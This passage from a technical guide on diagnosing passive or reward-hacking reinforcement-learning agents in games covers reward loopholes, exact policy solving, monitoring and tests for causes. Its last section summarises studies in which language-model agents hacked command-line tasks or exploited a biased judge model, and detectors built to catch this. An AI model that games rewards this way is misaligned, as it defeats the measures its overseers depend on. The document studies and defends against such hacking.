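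Training took much longer to reveal the problem. After 300 million steps, the reward rose sharply while the robot's success rate and the efficiency of its routes collapsed. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the loophole because their experiments were too small. If so, a short trial run is a poor substitute for a loop test, since a weak agent may miss a loophole that a stronger one would find.

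The researchers fixed the reward by treating the robot as facing directly away from the goal whenever it is outside the circle. Leaving the circle then cancels everything the robot gained by turning, as in potential-based shaping, and the robot loses 0.12 over the 12-step loop. The success rate rose from 76.5% to 82.0%. That comparison probably understates the damage from the faulty reward, because it uses each agent's best result during training, and the agent with the faulty reward got worse later.

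Long games have too many possible loops to list. Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode with some unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two episodes. They intended this comparison for the behaviour of trained agents, but a designer can also write both episodes by hand.

### Solving a small version exactly

The fifth check is to calculate the best policy, which is possible when a game has few enough situations. The usual method works backwards from the end. For the faulty duel, with an agent that can see the clock:

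1. With one step left, attacking is worth 0.4 + 0.005 = 0.405 and waiting is worth −0.5 + 0.005 = −0.495. The agent should attack.
2. With two steps left, attacking is still worth 0.405. Waiting is worth 0.005 now plus 0.99 × 0.405 on the next step, or 0.406. The agent should wait.
3. With three steps left, waiting is worth 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.406, or 0.407. Waiting remains better at every earlier step.

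The best policy therefore waits for 499 steps and then attacks, for a return of 0.499. None of the four hand-written policies does this, and all score lower. Solving for the best policy exactly can reveal tricks the designer didn't think of.

If the agent's observations won't include the clock, the designer has to solve for the best policy that is the same on every step, which is never to attack.

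Most real games are too large to solve, so the designer has to shrink them, for instance by using a smaller board or fewer units. Shortening the game is riskier because it can hide the fault. If the designer cuts the duel to 50 steps but keeps the other numbers, the bonuses total only 0.20 and discounting leaves 61% of the tie penalty. Never attacking is then worth about −0.1, compared with 0.405 for attacking at once, so the fault disappears for an agent without a clock. To keep the balance of the full game, the designer would have to lower the discount factor to about 0.904 and raise the bonus to about 0.048.

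### Screening games for draws

Sometimes the game's rules cause the lack of winners. *GameSmith* uses a language model to write new two-player games and tests each game before training on it. Two reference players, each trying to maximise its own score, play the game 40 times. At least 25% of these matches must have a winner, and the players must also use the game's main action. In a trading game, they must complete an average of at least one trade every two matches.

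The researchers added this test after a trading game passed the others despite a fault that random play had hidden. Random players traded often, but the scoring made every swap on offer a loss for at least one side, so players who tried to maximise their scores never traded and every game was a draw.

The test rejected only one of the 33 games on record. That game had a winner 20% of the time and averaged 0.23 trades. With the same training algorithm, 11–15% of matches in the generated games were draws by the end of training, compared with 25–31% in three older, hand-written games.

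The test probably explains little of that difference, since it removed so few games. One of the hand-written games was tic-tac-toe, which always ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, so more draws there can be a sign of skill. Draws also became more common in seven of the eight training runs on generated games, typically rising from about 4% to 12%. Passing the test before training therefore doesn't guarantee a stable draw rate.

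A similar test on the faulty duel could miss the problem. If the reference player maximises the reward and can't see the clock, it never attacks, and the duel fails the test. If it can see the clock, it waits 499 steps and attacks on the last one. Every game then has a winner and the duel passes, so a designer who cares about pace should also record how long each game takes.

### What these checks miss

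A reward can rank every policy on the designer's list correctly and still rank others wrongly. Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A simplified reward that ignores some distinctions between policies must therefore reverse some rankings, unless it ignores all distinctions.

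An example shows why random choices matter. Suppose half of all duels start in a good position, where attacks win 70% of the time, and half in a poor one, where they win 30%. The designer's true values are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −0.5 for a tie. For simplicity, the designer trains the agent with −1 for a tie, the same as for a loss, without discounting or a bonus.

If the agent always does the same thing in the same position, it has only four policies, and both rewards rank them identically. Attacking in both positions is best, followed by attacking only in good ones, attacking only in poor ones and never attacking. Now compare two policies that sometimes choose at random:

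| Policy | Gain over never attacking, true reward | Gain over never attacking, simplified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in half of good positions and no poor ones | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Attack in a fifth of good positions and all poor ones | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The first policy scores higher under the true reward, but the second scores higher under the simplified one. Training on the simplified reward could therefore move an agent from the first policy to the second, making it worse by the designer's standard.

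The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, a small adjustment to the policy can usually raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds when the choice is limited to policies close to the best, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

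Skalse and colleagues show that, for a finite list of policies, a reward can rank the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any ranking, for example by treating two policies as equal. But a reward that differs only by treating some policies as equal isn't always available, even when the list contains only the policies that never choose at random. The result helps a designer who can restrict the agent to a finite list, but it also means that testing a reward on four hand-written policies can't certify it.

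The theorem doesn't imply that a hackable reward will cause harm. In the example, both rewards have the same best policy, so an agent trained long enough should end up attacking in both positions. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal even if training would never come across it or the difference is tiny.

The checks also depend on the training program using the reward as written. The strictest driving reward subtracts 0.1 per step, so a car that stays parked for the full two minutes should lose 120. But according to Knox and colleagues, the program updated its estimates of future reward without using any trip that ran out of time. Those estimates therefore never reflected the full penalty for staying parked.

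These checks can't show whether an agent will learn the best policy. The 2017 StarCraft II reward based only on the game's result has no bonuses to collect and no loops, and its break-even probability of 0.5 is reasonable. It would pass every check here, yet none of the agents trained with it won a game. The Pommerman agents that failed and those that succeeded had the same reward, so checking the reward could not have predicted which would succeed.

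Correcting a reward can make learning harder. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a realistic collision penalty could stop a car from learning to drive, because while it still drives badly, it would earn more reward by not setting off. They reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

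A designer can get some warning of this problem by measuring how often an untrained agent's attacks succeed and comparing that rate with the break-even probability.

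## Detecting passivity in a trained agent and finding its cause

A reward can pass every check before training and still produce a passive agent, so designers also need to examine the agent itself. They can log a few simple measures while it trains. If the agent looks too cautious, they can test whether a bolder policy would do better and, if so, investigate why training didn't find one.

### What to record

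| Measure | Possible sign of passivity | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of games that end in a tie or at the time limit | High or rising | Evenly matched players also tie often |
| Length of games | Most games run to the limit | A passive agent that loses quickly has short games |
| Attacks per opportunity | Low or falling | Whether the missing attacks would have worked |
| Distance to the opponent | Large or growing | An agent can stand close and do nothing |
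| Return from each reward term | Mostly bonuses, little from winning | What another policy would have earned |
| Win rate against fixed opponents | Low or falling | Why the agent isn't winning |

A high tie rate doesn't by itself show that an agent is passive. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts draws at up to 65–75% of games at the elite human level and 95% for top chess engines, which play far better than any human. Some of the human draws are passive, since players sometimes repeat moves early on purpose to avoid a real game, but how many is unclear from the rate alone. Ties can also come from lack of skill. In three of the rule variants in *GameSmith*, nearly every game between random players ends in a draw, because random moves rarely complete the pattern that decides the game. A high tie rate is more worrying against an opponent that any competent player would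 beat, like the weak computer player in the 2017 StarCraft II experiment.

To count attacks per opportunity, a designer needs to define an opportunity without relying on the agent's judgement. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), a study of agents that play the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, uses a separate program to list the acceptable moves in each position. It labels a position an immediate win if the agent can win on its next move, and a conflict if the opponent is also one move from winning. In a shooting game, a similar program could count every step on which an enemy is visible and in range.

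Iskander and colleagues plotted how often their Roller Champions agents used each action during training. The agents made good use of two combination moves, the Uppercut and the Dive, but after 30 million training steps they almost never used a third, the Dodge Dive. A graph of total reward could not have shown which move they were neglecting. The designers concluded that the Dodge Dive was too weak, perhaps because it makes the player tumble, which is a bigger disadvantage when carrying the ball.

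But the graph can't confirm the designers' explanation, because the curve would look the same if the move were good and the agents had dropped it after a few clumsy attempts. Counts per episode can also mislead. Episodes in this project shrank from about 30 seconds to 15 as the agents learned to score, which would halve the counts even if the agents acted at the same rate.

Splitting the return by reward term comes closer to explaining a choice. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained the critic to estimate the future return from each term separately. The estimates add up to the usual total:

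Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

where Qᵢ is the expected return from term i after taking action a in state s, and wᵢ is that term's weight. A term can be large and still have no effect on the agent's choice, if the agent receives it whatever it does. The researchers therefore also measured each term's influence, meaning how much the direction in which training pushes the action changes when they leave that term out.

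They used these tools on a simulated two-legged walker that tended to stand still early in training on an obstacle course. At that stage, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward. The critic's estimate of the forward reward was close to zero, meaning it predicted almost no movement. They then started the fall penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it to full weight during training. Over ten runs, the walkers made significantly more progress early on.

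The influence measure describes the current policy and can't predict what the agent would learn under different weights. It also needs a critic that rates individual actions, which standard PPO doesn't have. Designers who use PPO can still add up the rewards the agent received from each term.

### Why a rising reward is not enough

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to log measures of the real task separately from the training reward, though even that may not be enough. In an account collected by Dharna and colleagues, Jakob Foerster describes the first attempts to train agents for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge without shaping rewards. The reward rose, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to win small battles. When they watched the games, they saw the agents running out of the area where the trained policy controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer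 player then took over the units and fought competently.

The agents had avoided the fighting they were supposed to learn. Their record of wins would probably have looked as good as their reward, but logging their distance to the enemy, or the share of steps on which the trained policy was in control, would have revealed the problem. The researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary.

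Self-play can hide a decline in another way. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other on a ten-by-ten grid. Each agent paints the squares it visits and can lock a square so that its opponent can't repaint it. Whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins. At one point the trained agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 4,000 more training games, it won only 21.6%. Its win rate in self-play stayed near 50% throughout because the two agents were adapting to each other.

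Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, found a similar gap in a language model that learned to negotiate by self-play. Two players trade five kinds of resources, and the one whose holdings end up worth more wins. The model's reward and the length of its games both rose during training, while its win rate against a fixed opponent, a version of Gemini 2.0, collapsed. A win earned 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a format error carried a penalty of 1.5. Wins and losses cancel out, so the two players' average reward can rise only if they make fewer format errors. A rising average would therefore not be evidence of better negotiating.

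These two studies show a gap in monitoring. Singh attributes the decline to agents specialising in playing each other, and Wang and colleagues attribute theirs to play that had become too uniform. The same gap could also hide passivity, because two copies of an agent that both stop attacking would still be evenly matched.

Wang and colleagues track uniform results with a number they call match entropy:

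H = −(p_win ln p_win + p_draw ln p_draw + p_loss ln p_loss) / ln 3

The normalized entropy of game outcomes is 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common, and 0 when every game ends the same way. If 98% of games are draws and the rest are split evenly between wins and losses, it is about 0.10. It would be the same if the agent won 98% of its games and the rest were split evenly between draws and losses, so a designer should also look at the percentages of wins, draws and losses.

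Regular games against fixed opponents would have revealed both declines. To detect passivity, designers should include an opponent that stays out of danger and rarely makes mistakes, because one that moves at random may defeat itself while the agent hides.

### Ruling out justified caution

The most direct test is to have a more aggressive player face the same opponents as the agent and compare how often each wins. That player could be a hand-written attacker, an earlier version of the agent that attacked more, or a human expert. Some of the opponents should be strong, because aggressive play that beats weak opponents may fail against strong ones.

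Designers can judge an agent's passivity better from human players' results than from how they usually play. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player of the board game Diplomacy, on an agent called Diplodocus. When it played Germany, it built mainly fleets and left its border with France weakly defended. Zijlstra found this extremely effective and suspected that experienced players would do better on average by copying it, but he was reluctant to risk throwing away a good game. A designer who used normal expert play as the standard would have considered a more timid agent sensible.

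When no bold player is available, a designer can train one. The policy that does best against a fixed set of opponents is called a best response. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses ordinary reinforcement learning to approximate it in games too large for an exact calculation, and suggests measuring both the challenger's performance and how much training it needs. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Challengers trained for a million steps against a frozen early version of Solly earned about 1.0 per round, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions.

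Both papers look for an opponent that can beat the agent, which is the wrong way to detect passivity because an agent that hides well may be impossible to beat and still never win. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) similarly warns that an agent can be hard to exploit without being strong.

To test for passivity, the designer should freeze the opponents' policies and train a replacement for the cautious agent, rewarding it only for the real goal. If the replacement wins more, the original agent was passive, at least against those opponents. If it doesn't, the caution may be justified, or the replacement may have given up attacking for the same reason as the original. Starting the replacement from a policy that already attacks makes it less likely that the replacement gave up in the same way.

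### Tests that separate the causes

Once a bolder policy has done better, the designer can look for the cause. The table lists the expected results for a game like the duel, with a tie penalty and an agent that can't see the clock.

| Test | A bonus makes waiting pay | The tie penalty comes too late | Learned avoidance | A coding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force attacks from saved positions | Attacking returns less than waiting, with or without discounting | Attacking returns less only with discounting | A skilled attacker's return is higher than the return from waiting | The attack fails to register, or waiting returns less than the critic estimates |
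| Remove the bonus and retrain | The agent attacks | It still waits | It usually still waits | Depends on the error |
| Start from a policy that attacks | Training undoes it | Training undoes it | It keeps attacking | Training may undo it |
| Set the discount factor to 1 | It still waits | It attacks | It usually still waits | Depends on the error |
| Show the clock | It attacks at the last moment | It attacks at the last moment | It still waits | Depends on the error |
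| Train against easy opponents, then the usual ones | It goes back to waiting | It goes back to waiting | It keeps attacking | Depends on the error |
| Inspect the masks and the time-limit code | No fault | No fault | No fault | A fault |

The code check should come first because it takes little time and a coding error can produce the same behavior as the other causes. The program for Singh's first agent was supposed to give a bonus for each new lock, but it gave 0.05 for every existing lock on every step. Five locks placed at step 50 therefore earned 50 points over the rest of the game, while each new square earned 0.1 and winning earned nothing. The program also determined the winner by comparing total rewards instead of counting squares, so its record of wins was unreliable. If the agent uses action masks, the designer should confirm that they let it attack whenever the game allows an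 attack. Missing masks can also cause passivity, as with the early Roller Champions agents that ended up doing nothing.

To force attacks, the designer needs a game that can return to an exact position, as the Gomoku program can. From each saved position, the designer plays one continuation in which the agent is made to attack and another in which it follows its own policy, and repeats both until luck averages out. If the agent's attacks fail, a skilled player should try the same positions. If that player succeeds, this suggests that the agent lacks practice.

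In very small games, a designer can calculate the best policy exactly instead of sampling, as Jueng did for the agents that headed for the pits.

The effect of removing a reward term is harder to interpret when the term is a penalty. If the agent attacks after the penalty is removed, the penalty may have been too large, or it may have discouraged the agent only while it was unskilled. The designer can check by restoring the penalty once the agent is skilled. The walkers of MacGlashan and colleagues finished training with the full fall penalty, so its final size had not been the obstacle.

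Designers also need to retrain an agent several times, because results can vary widely between runs. When Singh removed the reward for winning from the corrected program, the agent won 87.1% of its games against a random opponent, compared with an average of 77.1% for the complete version. This single run doesn't establish that removing the reward improved play, because the complete version's ten runs ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, and the one with the same random seed reached 93.9%.

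Designers can tell from the critic's estimates that an agent is missing information about time, even before they change its inputs. MacGlashan and colleagues found this with a simulated spacecraft. After touchdown, the simulator waited many steps before giving the landing reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed during the wait. The critic's estimate of that reward stayed flat when it should have risen. Adding a timer that started when the craft stopped moving made the estimates much more accurate.

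If the agent was trained through self-play, the designer should also try training an agent against an opponent that never attacks first. If each player had been waiting for the other to take the risk, the agent should now learn to attack, since waiting can only bring a tie.

### Diagnosing the duel

Suppose a designer trains an agent that cannot see the clock on the faulty duel, with its tie penalty of 0.5, bonus of 0.005 per valid action and discount factor of 0.99. Early in training, the agent attacked in nearly every game and won 70% of them. Now each of its 1,000 test games lasts 500 steps and ends in a tie. Its average discounted return has risen from about 0.41 to 0.49, so the reward curve shows no sign of a problem.

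1. The designer checks the code by playing one game to the time limit. The training target for the last step is −0.5 + 0.005 = −0.495, as it should be. If the program had treated the timeout as an interruption, the target would have been about −0.10. The game also accepts an attack on every step.
2. The designer forces an attack at the start of 1,000 games, and the agent wins about 700. Waiting wins none, so the agent is passive.
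3. The designer compares the returns. Attacking at once returns 0.405 and waiting returns 0.493. Split by term, attacking gains 0.403 from the final result but gives up 0.492 in bonuses.
4. Without discounting, attacking still returns 0.405, while waiting returns 2.00. A late tie penalty can't explain this, because the full penalty now counts and waiting is even further ahead. The bonus is the likely cause.
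5. The designer starts a new run from the early policy that attacked, and training undoes it again. This rules out learned avoidance. In several further runs without the bonus, the agents keep attacking.

The result of the third step depends on which positions the designer saves. When fewer than 235 steps remain, attacking returns more than waiting for the tie, because fewer bonuses are left and the tie penalty is closer. A designer who saved positions only from the second half of the game might have wrongly concluded that the reward favoured attacking, and blamed the agent's passivity on learned avoidance.

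The designer also needs to force enough attacks to measure the win rate precisely. The bonus raises the break-even win probability to 74.4%, 4.4 percentage points above the agent's true win rate. With 100 forced attacks, the typical error in the measured win rate is 4.6 points, so the designer couldn't reliably tell which side of the threshold the agent was on. About 430 attacks would cut the error to 2.2 points, half the gap.

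Removing the bonus fixes this agent, but the late tie penalty would still keep an agent that loses most of its attacks waiting.

### Automatic detectors of reward hacking

Several research teams have tried to automate part of this work. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors for agents that play Atari games, control simulated robots or move around grids. One detector flags episodes with an unusual ratio between the training reward and a separate measure of the true objective. Another flags unusual sequences of actions.

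Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The combined system caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. In 1,000 episodes with the same rate of hacking, it would catch 174 cases, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives two different values, 0.808 and 0.863, for the same overall measure of accuracy.

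Shihab and colleagues mention pausing Tetris to avoid losing, which is close to running out the clock, as an example of reward hacking. But they did not test their system on Tetris, and they report no separate results for passivity. The system also learns what is normal from other episodes, so it could miss an agent that has been passive since early in training. It also needs a measure of the true objective, which in a competitive game would usually be the win rate, and designers can monitor the win rate without a detector.

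Other recent detectors are for language models. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small neural network on records of agents doing command-line tasks. It caught 83% of the hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest attempts. When the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning, it caught 9% at the same rate of false alarms. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. Most game-playing agents write no reasoning, so the lower figures better indicate how such a detector might do on them. The researchers didn't test it on games or passivity.

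Testing a detector is easier when the designer knows in advance where the hacking is. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on rewards from another model acting as a judge, and added a known bias to the judge, such as a bonus for self-praising answers. Hacking appeared in six of their eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They had a language-model agent search the training logs for the point where the hacking began. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds loopholes into text-based games, designed so that a program can verify whether a model has used them.

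Neither project tests for passivity, but designers could use the same method. They could train some agents with a bonus large enough to make waiting worthwhile and others without it, then measure how often a detector correctly identifies which group an agent belongs to.
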